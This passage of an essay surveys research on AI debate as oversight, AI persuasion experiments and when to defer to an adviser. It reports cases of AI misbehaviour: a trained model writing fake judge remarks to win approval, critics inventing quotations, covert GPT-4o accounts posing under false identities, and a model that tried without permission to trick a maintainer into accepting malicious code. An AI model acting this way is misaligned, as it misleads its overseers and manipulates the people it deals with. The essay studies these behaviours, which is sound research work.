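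But the experiment used only five pairs of models, and the critics were free to agree with the answer if they thought it was right. The judges that benefited became about as accurate as their critics. So the experiment shows that a weak judge can make good use of an honest second opinion, but not that it would detect a critic's attempt to mislead it. A second round of argument made no difference, although in theory the replies should expose a lie.

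Where debate worked, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and accepted right ones about as often as before. This matters if developers use the verdicts as training rewards, because a system rewarded for wrong answers will learn to produce more of them.

### A wider gap between judge and debater

If weaker judges depend on checking, they should do worse as the capability gap grows, because they can check less. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much worse. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They then had models judge debates between other models, and counted a judge as winning if it picked the right answer. From the results for every pairing of judge and debater, they calculated Elo ratings for judging and debating skill,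 like those used for chess players, and fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability.

On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but the debaters' capability made judging neither harder nor easier. Engels and colleagues expected this, because the two debaters in each debate improve together. They see it as good news, since a judge may remain effective even when the debaters are extremely persuasive. But judges did not become more accurate with better debaters, as they should have if truth's advantage grew with the debaters' skill. In these results, accuracy depended on the judge's own ability. That fits the view that the weaker party's understanding sets the limit, though here it limits how much the judge can be helped as well as how far it can be misled.

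Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines to a larger gap. They estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time when the strongest system was 400 points above the weakest overseer, and less often as the gap widened. A coin toss would succeed 50 per cent of the time. These estimates already include the benefit of letting the weakest system work through a chain of intermediate ones, each overseeing the next, with whatever number of links gives the best result.

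That estimate is good reason to doubt that debate will keep working as the gap widens, but we shouldn't rely on the number. The models tested spanned only 274 points in general ability, so a gap of 400 lies well outside the data. The study used 20 questions from each of four collections, and in one of the four, judges hardly improved with general ability. The debaters were also following instructions and had no training in debate.

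### Training debaters to win

Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. In training, the developer rewards a system for answers that a judge approves. If the judge makes mistakes, the system may learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Debaters are much more likely to find a judge's weaknesses in training than in a single debate, because they get many thousands of chances.

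Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that self-play training did, again on questions about hidden texts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model at Google DeepMind on hard mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model that could solve about two thirds of the problems and did not change during training. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers didn't use the right answers as rewards, but they knew them and so could see when the judge was being fooled.

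First they trained the model, with no opponent, to produce solutions that the judge would approve. The judge approved more and more of them, but the share of correct answers rose and then fell. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about nine in ten of the model's solutions contained remarks written as though they came from the judge or the critic. The model also used authoritative language and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

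A sentence written as if by the judge is no reason to think a solution is correct, so this is one of the clearest cases of a more capable system steering a less capable one without giving it a reason. It supports the view that the stronger system can bypass the judge's understanding, at least where the judge is an AI system that never learns from its mistakes. A person who kept finding her own supposed verdict in the solutions would probably become suspicious.

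Then the researchers added a critic. The same model now played both parts, and it earned a reward as the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the tricks that had worked without an opponent did not take hold. The best accuracy the model reached on new problems was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic. Training on the right answers themselves gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed

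(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Two points is a small gain. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. They describe this as the first evidence that training by debate reduces reward hacking when the judge is a fixed AI system.

The critic did not become honest, though. The researchers had instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but later it rarely conceded anything and complained about ambiguities in the wording of problems. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think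 that without such restrictions, debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge. They cite a parallel experiment in which solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered. The critic then invented quotations, put its accusations in capital letters, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the first debater reply made the judge more reliable and the solutions more accurate, even though that debater also used capital letters. The extra round made no difference with the stronger judge. The weaker judge therefore needed more argument, as the theory of debate would predict.

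A second opponent may help even without being trained to win. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 answers to each problem and favouring those a weak judge liked best. In two of three kinds of task, this selection eventually made answers less accurate, and adding a critic reduced the problem. Also selecting the critic's most effective criticisms made no measurable difference. The study covered only 28 problems, however, and the critic might matter more under heavier optimisation pressure.

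In one side experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the right answers, and it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones quite well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too erratically for the critic to learn from them. A capable system may therefore be able to tell that an answer is wrong and still be unable to convince a weaker judge. People who think a weaker mind's understanding limits how much others can influence it would expect this, but the limit applies to honest advisers as well as dishonest ones.

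### Telling the positions apart

None of these experiments combines a real gap in reasoning with human judges and debaters trained to win. A better test would use problems whose answers the researchers know, and which people can read in full but cannot solve, such as hard mathematics or errors in long programs. The same people would judge debates between weaker and stronger AI systems, all trained to persuade them. Others would hear a single system argue for an answer. The researchers would again record people's beliefs beforehand and count the switches in each direction.

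If people's understanding limits how much a system can influence them, beyond some point stronger systems should change no more minds than weaker ones, whichever answer they defend. If a capable system can bypass understanding, stronger systems should get more people to accept false answers, including people who had good grounds for rejecting them. If checking can substitute for understanding, judges' accuracy should rise with the debaters' ability, but only on problems where the dispute depends on a step the judge can test. The researchers could vary whether judges can check such a step by letting some run a piece of the program and others only read about it.

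The researchers could test whether judges were responding to reasons by replacing the decisive step in some winning arguments with an irrelevant one of the same length and tone. A judge who still gave the same verdict was probably not relying on that step. This would separate judges who followed an argument from those who merely liked how it sounded, though it wouldn't settle what philosophers mean by a reason. To test Holland and colleagues' worry about hidden aims, the researchers could also tell some debaters to defend only true answers while trying to make the judge trust a particular company, then ask the judge about the company afterwards.

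## What moves people who talk with persuasive AI, and does greater capability add to it?

Most people who ask an AI system a question hear its answer with no opponent to point out its mistakes. If the system is trying to change their minds, they may respond to what it tells them, which they can assess, or to something else, such as its confidence or the length of its messages. Researchers disagree about how much each matters, and about whether more capable systems persuade better and by how much. If understanding limits influence, content should account for most of the persuasion, and extra capability should soon stop helping. If a capable system can bypass understanding, it should find ways to move people that depend little on the merits of what it tells them.

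Much of the evidence comes from researchers connected with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI systems. AISI's review *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (December 2026) draws on dozens of its studies, with more than 80,000 participants.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. The experts could prepare in advance and compete for cash prizes.

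In the first three experiments, participants rated their support for a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people's attitudes by 13.9 points on average, compared with the control group. In the third, professional canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points, and the AI systems moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Among people who had initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with the various groups of humans.

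| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before replying (seconds) | Points behind the unrestricted AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI systems held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI systems | 294 | Under 1 | – |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them, reviewed their earlier conversations and saw what the system would have written at key moments. They still lost to the unrestricted systems, but they tied with systems limited to about the same message length and reply time as theirs.

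The AI systems' lead therefore seems to come mostly from how much they can write in a few minutes. Speed is part of the capability gap, so this is a real but fairly mundane advantage of a more capable agent. With the same word count and time, the AI systems were about as persuasive as well-prepared humans. *This House Debates AI* (2026) reports a similar result from Oxford-style debates against human experts, where a language model won 51.2 per cent of its debates and ranked sixth out of 21 debaters. Raters generally scored it higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on how convincing or original it was.

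The rules may also have exaggerated the gap. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copy-and-paste and stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply. A canvasser who could paste in prepared answers would have been faster.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £820,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 7 pence per person and Claude an extra 21 pence. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, but the larger difference was in how much donors gave.

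This is better evidence than a change on a rating scale, because the money was real. But Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away part of an unexpected pound may be weak evidence about larger donations. That seems right, especially as the researchers supplied the money. When participants received another pound about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

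### Claims too many to check

The unrestricted AI systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. Across the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, no clear difference remained between AI and human persuaders.

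Participants' own ratings suggest that information mattered too. When the researchers slowed the AI systems down, participants rated the arguments about 12 points weaker and how much they had learned about 12 points lower. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only about half as much, and they found the slower systems more human. If the AI systems had persuaded people mainly through warmth, we would expect those ratings to have changed the most.

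The slower systems also wrote less and gave people longer to think, so the restriction doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. But a larger study had already found the same pattern when it varied the instructions given to AI systems. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and presenting facts and evidence. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion on average.

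These claims were often false. Models told to use facts were more persuasive but tended to be less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78 per cent under other strategies. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points and make 22 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

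Falsehood doesn't seem to make these systems persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. More likely, a system under pressure to produce many claims runs out of good ones. In the 2026 contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

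Whether such claims count as reasons that the listener grasps depends on how much grasping requires. Suppose an AI system tells a man that a congestion charge in another city cut childhood asthma by a fifth. He follows the argument completely, in that he understands the claim and sees why it would support a similar charge in his own city. But he doesn't know whether it is true, and at 37 claims in 14 minutes he would hear a new one about every 23 seconds. He could check one or two at most. For the rest, he has to rely on whether they sound plausible and whether the speaker seems trustworthy, and people in these experiments judged both badly.

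Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more people, and each has different implications for whether people are moved by reasons they can grasp. One is that each claim adds a little to the case, which would mean people are weighing reasons, even if some of the supposed facts are false. Another is that a longer list is more likely to include the one consideration that matters to a particular listener. A father whose daughter has asthma might ignore 36 claims about traffic and respond to the one about children's health. He would clearly be influenced by a reason he can grasp, and he would need to check only that claim.

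The third possibility is that people treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. This is often sensible with human speakers, because someone defending a weak position tends to run out of things to say. When an AI system can quickly produce dozens of claims for whichever side it is assigned, the number is no longer evidence of a strong case. A listener swayed by it would have misjudged the speaker more than grasped a reason for the policy, and people's epistemic vigilance is weakest when they judge speakers.

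The data cannot yet distinguish between these explanations. Among human persuaders, the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words, so people were probably not just impressed by long messages. Researchers could help settle the question by giving listeners the same 37 claims in random order, letting them mark the ones that changed their minds, and then telling them which of those were false. People who had weighed the claims should move back toward their original views if the ones they marked were false, while people who had been impressed by the length of the list might not.

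### Getting people to act

Changing someone's opinion is often only a step towards getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The two experiments had 14,779 participants in all.

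A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, a news report on AISI's review, says the second increase was from about 21 to about 40 per cent.

In the second experiment, the AI systems followed one of eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of increasingly specific commitments added 20.6. A system free to combine all the strategies did best, adding 23.7 points.

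Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much a version of the AI system changed attitudes and how many signatures it obtained. With only fifteen versions in the first experiment and eight in the second, they could not rule out a moderate correlation. The reversal in the information strategy's ranking is harder to dismiss.

The AI systems did not necessarily get people to sign by bypassing their reasoning. The effect on signatures was concentrated among people who already supported the petition, while the effect on attitudes was concentrated among people who didn't. A woman who already thinks that pigs should have more space has a reason to sign, so she may only need to be asked whether she has two minutes to do it now. The subliminal Red Bull experiment also seemed to push people towards what they were inclined to want anyway.

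The series of commitments is more troubling. The AI system first gets someone to agree that animals matter, then that people should act on their values, then that she intends to act on hers, until refusing to sign would seem inconsistent. This resembles shaping a dog's behaviour one small step at a time. She can understand every step, but their order makes it awkward to refuse at the end. The AI system also has instructions not to reveal that it is trying to persuade her. Even so, the tactic gained only about four points over plain information, so most of the AI system's effect may not depend on it.

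### A target that only responds to information

A more direct test of whether people respond to information or to something else is to compare them with a listener that can respond only to information. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built such a listener for *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. (Theory of mind is the ability to understand others by what they believe and want.) In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals by deciding which facts to reveal. In one scenario, the proposals are AI policies that affect safety, speed of development and public trust. The target starts out knowing five of the nine relevant facts, and the persuader knows all nine.

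Suppose the target values safety, speed and trust equally. It gives a proposal one point for each of these it knows the proposal helps, subtracts one for each it knows the proposal harms, and ignores effects it doesn't know about. The persuader wants it to choose proposal A.

| Proposal | Target's score at first | After hearing two chosen facts | If it knew everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
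| B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The target initially prefers C. The persuader tells it that A improves safety and that C damages public trust, so it switches to A. The persuader doesn't mention that B would improve both speed and trust. With all the facts, the target would have chosen B.

In the first experiment, the target was a computer program that updated its scores in this way and ignored everything else, including charm and repetition. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well when persuaders could see the program's information and preferences, but no better than chance when they had to find these out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions.

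The program answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked, so o3 apparently failed to ask what it needed to know and plan around the answers. Yet when Moore and colleagues replaced the program with human targets, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, both when the targets played an assigned role and when the researchers measured changes in the targets' real beliefs. The advantage was statistically significant only when the persuaders could see what the target knew and valued. The researchers conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning around their mental states, for instance by using rhetoric.

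This is some of the best evidence that AI systems move people in ways that would not move a listener who responds only to information. Another explanation for part of it is that people are more cooperative than the program. If someone volunteers that she cares most about safety, the persuader doesn't have to find that out and can then win with relevant facts. Moore and colleagues mention both cooperativeness and susceptibility to rhetoric. To separate the two, they could use a program that volunteers its preferences as freely as people do but still ignores rhetoric.

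The program was also less rational than it sounds, since it did not account for why the persuader had told it so little about B. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion would have done so, because she knows what the prosecutor wants. People can be suspicious in the same way, so a person could be harder to steer than the program in this respect.

### Manipulative tactics

If people are moved mainly by appeals to fear, guilt and the like, a system that uses more of these appeals should persuade more people. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in their nine studies of public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting people to favour one option. In one condition they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone or make things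 up. A third group read information cards that favoured one side.

The model used manipulative tactics when told to, and it changed what people believed and did. Participants had to give their opinion, make a commitment and make a decision involving money. But how often the model used these tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed. Results also differed between topics and between countries, so a finding about British voters may not hold for Indian investors.

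This result counts against the idea that manipulation is a reliable shortcut for a capable system, but it doesn't show that manipulation is harmless or never works. One well-chosen lie may have more effect than ten clumsy appeals to guilt, and a count of tactics would miss that. The result is also compatible with the 2025 experiment in which a manipulative system led many more people to a harmful financial choice than a neutral one did. The neutral system was presumably not pushing people towards the harmful option, so the comparison doesn't show whether honest-sounding arguments for that option would have worked as well.

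### More capable persuaders

The most direct evidence on whether persuasive power grows with capability comes from the 2025 study, whose models differed enormously in the amount of computing used to train them. Across all the models, ten times as much computing was associated with 1.6 points more persuasion. If that trend continued, adding ten points by scale alone would take about two million times as much computing.

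Larger models were also not reliably more persuasive among those that AI companies had refined in their own ways after the initial training. A newer version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, although both were thought to be much larger. It also did about three points better than an older version of GPT-4o thought to be the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that improvements in persuasion are more likely to come from this later training than from size.

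Training for persuasion made some models considerably more persuasive. The researchers used over 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. The persuader then wrote at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older GPT-4o, but it added only about 0.6 points on average to the companies' own models. The method is close to that of Dezfouli and colleagues, who trained their adversary on a simulated person before testing it on real people.

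Personalisation added even less. The researchers gave some models a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and politics. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method added more than one point. This is surprising because many people expect a capable AI system to persuade by working out each listener's weak points. Perhaps a system learns enough from the person's replies anyway, or perhaps a few facts about a person don't predict well what would persuade them. The experiments didn't test an assistant that had read somebody's messages for five years, which would know far more.

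Skill made little difference among humans too. According to Faisal, the AI systems in the 2026 contest beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points and champion debaters by 6.0, so years of debating seem to have added only about two points. Individual persuaders within each human group also differed little in persuasiveness. This supports the view that returns to intelligence in persuasion diminish quickly, at least in a short conversation with a stranger about politics.

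The gains from extra claims seem to diminish as well. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points, or about 2.6 for each doubling. At that rate, another 4 points would take well over a hundred claims. If the claims stayed the same length, a person would have to read over 5,000 words in 14 minutes, which is faster than most people read. An AI system could try to write shorter claims or choose better ones, but it couldn't gain much more by adding claims.

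### AI systems persuading each other

Two agents can be unequal because one is strong or because the other is weak. Experiments with people can't easily separate these, but experiments with AI systems can, because researchers can choose both the persuader and the model being persuaded. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had models argue about matters of opinion and try to talk each other out of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Weaker models were generally easier to persuade, while using a stronger persuader made much less difference.

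In these experiments, the listener's ability mattered most. If the same holds for people, that is reassuring, because the capability gap between people and AI systems is widening as AI improves, while people's ability to resist presumably stays about the same. But the questions were fairly simple, and the persuaders were arguing for answers that the listener had already got right. A stronger persuader might have a larger advantage on hard questions, where the listener has less knowledge to rely on.

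The experiments also found influence that bypasses reasons. Some models write out their working before they answer. When the persuader included this working in its message, the listener gave in 65.8 per cent of the time, compared with 46.3 per cent without it. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the working with other text of the same length.

| What the persuader's message included | Share of listeners persuaded |
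|---|---|
| No working | 46.3% |
| Its real working | 65.8% |
| Meaningless filler | 62.3% |
| Random text | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated over and over | 70.9% |

Filler is no reason to believe anything, yet it had nearly as much effect as real working, and repetition had more. Content still mattered when the researchers inserted another model's working on the same question. Only 32.4 per cent then gave in, probably because that working often contradicted the persuader's answer. Models that worked through the question themselves before responding were harder to talk out of a correct answer, just as the AI judges who checked a critic's objections were harder to fool.

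A page of random text would hardly persuade a person, so this weakness doesn't carry over directly. It does matter for people who rely on a weaker AI system to protect them from a stronger one, because a filter that is swayed by long messages would let through the long messages that a fast persuader can produce.

### From paid conversations to ordinary life

Researchers measured all of these effects in people they had paid to take part in a conversation. Outside an experiment, people who don't want to spend fifteen minutes discussing congestion charges can close the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this in all three of their studies, and suggest that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. Mercier made the same point about persuasive books that hardly anyone reads.

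The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers followed up with people from the contest with human experts, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human experts' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A shift of about two points is still remarkable so long after a single conversation, but it is much too small to amount to control over what anyone believes.

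Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, thinks that the laboratory results overstate how persuasive current AI systems are. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, spreading ideologies and capturing attention, and distinguishes four levels: the median human, the median professional, the best humans (such as Bill Clinton in a political conversation) and the superhuman. Linch places current AI systems between the first two. The experiments suggest that they rank higher, but if they were generally more persuasive than professional persuaders, we would expect to see more of the consequences.

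That is a reasonable argument, but its strength depends on whether we would notice covert influence, which leaves few traces when it works well. Linch describes a case outside the laboratory in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post their opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts seem to have changed minds more often than about 98 per cent of human users. In OpenAI's test, where paid raters judged arguments GPT-4o had written in the style of the same forum, the model had reached only about the 78th percentile.

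The accounts also used false identities. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Ethical rules keep most researchers from testing such tactics, so experiments may underestimate what an unscrupulous user could achieve. But people on that forum had asked to be persuaded, which makes them even less typical than paid participants. The lies worked by giving readers false reasons to trust the accounts, and readers understood those reasons.

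AISI's review lists other reported cases. State-linked groups have used AI to create false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. Extremists have used it to recruit on a larger scale. In one of AISI's own cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, a model tried, without permission, to trick the human maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. As AISI points out, such cases show that people and AI systems are attempting this kind of influence, but not how well it works.

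They also suggest that political opinions may be the wrong thing to measure. An effect that fades quickly limits propaganda more than fraud, because an AI system trying to get a false job applicant hired has to convince one recruiter once, and it doesn't matter if the recruiter has doubts six months later.

Long relationships could matter more than either. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, described studies that followed people who used AI systems for companionship. Over time they wanted more of this companionship but enjoyed it less, and systems that acted moderately eager for a relationship produced the strongest attachment. Someone attached to an AI system has a motive to please it that a stranger in a 14-minute conversation would not have. The patient who agreed to take a drug for the sake of her relationship with her doctor had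 a similar motive.

### Forecasts of superhuman persuasion

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman in general intelligence. In one sense this has already happened, since AI systems beat every kind of human expert that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. But people who worry about superhuman persuasion usually mean AI that could get almost anyone to do almost anything, and an advantage of six points out of a hundred falls far short of that.

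Greater capability could add much more to persuasion than today's experiments show, because they leave out most of what a capable persuader could use. They test single text conversations between strangers, with models that mostly have no special training in persuasion and know little about the listener. Published results also lag behind the technology. The newest models in the 2026 contest, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were no longer the strongest available by the end of that year.

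Sceptics can reply that several supposed sources of superhuman persuasion have already been tested. Larger models, personal information and psychological tactics each added little or nothing to what plain facts achieved in changing attitudes. The trend over time is modest too. In the 2025 study, models instructed to use facts moved people by 10.6 points on average. In 2026, mostly newer models with the same instructions moved them by about 14. The issues and participants differed, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that persuasiveness is starting to grow explosively. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention theories of communication in which there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded.

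Much depends on how the effects of repeated conversations combine. If each conversation left a lasting shift of 1.9 points and the shifts added up, seven of them would move someone by about 13 points permanently. The total may well be smaller, since the best arguments come first and the listener may get bored or suspicious. It could also be larger, if the listener comes to trust the AI system and stops checking what it tells them. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future research. An experiment would have to follow people through months of ordinary use, with some of them talking to a system that had a hidden aim, and it would be hard to get their informed consent without revealing that aim.

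## When it is reasonable to defer to an adviser one cannot fully follow

A listener who stops checking what an adviser tells her may have become careless, or she may have learned that the adviser is nearly always right. Suppose Maria can't follow her adviser's argument about the rock, but turns down the house on the hill because the adviser has been right about forty other houses. One could say that she is acting on a reason she fully grasps, the adviser's record, or that she has given up reasoning about the house and let the adviser decide.

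If the first description is right, a far more capable agent can steer people through reasons they grasp even when they understand none of its arguments. If the second is right, winning people's trust is a way around their reasoning. The first seems right about Maria's decision whom to believe, and the second about her decision on the rock, which she hasn't thought through herself. So her reasoning protects her only to the extent that her grounds for trusting the adviser are good.

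### When following beats deciding

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of when people should let someone else's judgement replace their own. His account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) mainly concerns political authority, but it fits expert advice fairly well. According to his normal justification thesis, a person normally has authority over a follower if the follower would comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by following that person's directives than by weighing those reasons himself. These must be the follower's own reasons. Maria wants a safe house she can afford, so skill at finding houses that pay a high commission gives an adviser no authority over her choice.

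Raz also held that an authority's directive replaces the reasons it is based on, rather than being weighed alongside them. If two business partners take a dispute to an arbitrator, she should weigh the reasons that bear on their case. Once she has decided, they shouldn't weigh her decision against those reasons, because she has already counted them.

Always deferring to a more reliable adviser can be reasonable, even though it can look like throwing away information. Suppose Maria and her adviser each judge whether 100 houses are sound. She judges 70 correctly and the adviser 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average they will disagree about 34 houses, and the adviser will be right about 27 of those. Maria gets 90 right if she always defers, but only 70 if she follows her own judgement whenever they disagree, the same as if she had no adviser. She can do better than 90 only by recognising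 cases in which she is more likely to be right than the adviser.

Maria can sometimes safely ignore the adviser, as when a report describes a different house, but she may have no way of noticing the adviser's worst mistakes. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by very little. Another total might be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing until they did the sum again.

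Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing whom to marry is an obvious candidate, and the woman's choice between a job abroad and her elderly father may be another.

Gaus's test, which asks what a respectable amount of reasoning would reveal, seemed to give Maria a sufficient reason to buy the house. But Baccarini (2013), in *Having a Reason and Distributive Justice in the Order of Public Reason*, points out that Gaus saw reasoning as a social activity. People who have thought harder than anyone could demand can pass on their conclusions to others who couldn't repeat the steps. Sometimes the others can have only a reason to trust them, and without one they needn't accept the conclusion. Maria can find out in ten minutes that an adviser with an excellent record opposes the purchase, which seems enough to defeat her ten-minute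 argument for buying.

So deferring can be rational. But Maria needs grounds for thinking that the adviser is competent and that it is serving her aims rather than someone else's.

### The adviser and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman can imagine an AI system advising a company's leaders, but they doubt that one should run the company. Their AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision, perhaps recommends one, and explains how it would improve something the managers can measure. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The managers decide, and can later check whether market share has risen. An AI chief executive would instead choose a strategy that has no short justification and need not make measurable progress at each step. People would have to follow it blindly, because it works only if the company sticks to it.

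Advice that one cannot fully follow can be like a chess program's decision to sacrifice its queen. The queen is the most valuable piece, so giving it up usually looks like a blunder. The move may be right because the program has a good answer to every possible reply, another good answer to every reply after that, and so on. The only full explanation may be the tree of all these moves.

Such a tree soon becomes too big to read. Suppose the opponent has 30 legal replies at each turn and the program has to show one good answer to each. There are 30 lines to check after one exchange, 900 after two, and 30⁵, or 24.3 million, after five. At ten seconds per line, checking them all would take nearly eight years of nonstop work. A strong player would dismiss most replies at a glance, but even ten serious replies per turn would leave 100,000 lines. She could instead play the opponent's side and see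 whether the program wins, but like the judge of a debate, she would see only a few paths through the tree.

A chess player can decide whether to defer to a program more easily than a company's board can, because the aim of the game is fixed and thousands of finished games show how good the program is. Barak and Edelman note that teams of a human and a program consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, presumably because the human would no longer add anything. A player who could consult such a program but insisted on understanding every move before making it would lose more games.

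Companies rarely have such a clear record to go on. Barak and Edelman think boards are unlikely to trust an AI chief executive blindly, since people disagree even about how good human chief executives are. That is plausible, but if chief executives are so hard to judge, a board would also struggle to notice that it had trusted the wrong one.

People may also come to understand what they first had to take on trust. Barak and Edelman say that experts puzzled by an AlphaZero move often understand it by the end of the game. Similarly, quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates now learn it.

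### Teaching grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach some of AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

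Each grandmaster tried to solve some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions without any verbal explanation, and then tried new puzzles based on the same patterns.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. They did better on eight of the thirteen patterns, the same on three and worse on two.

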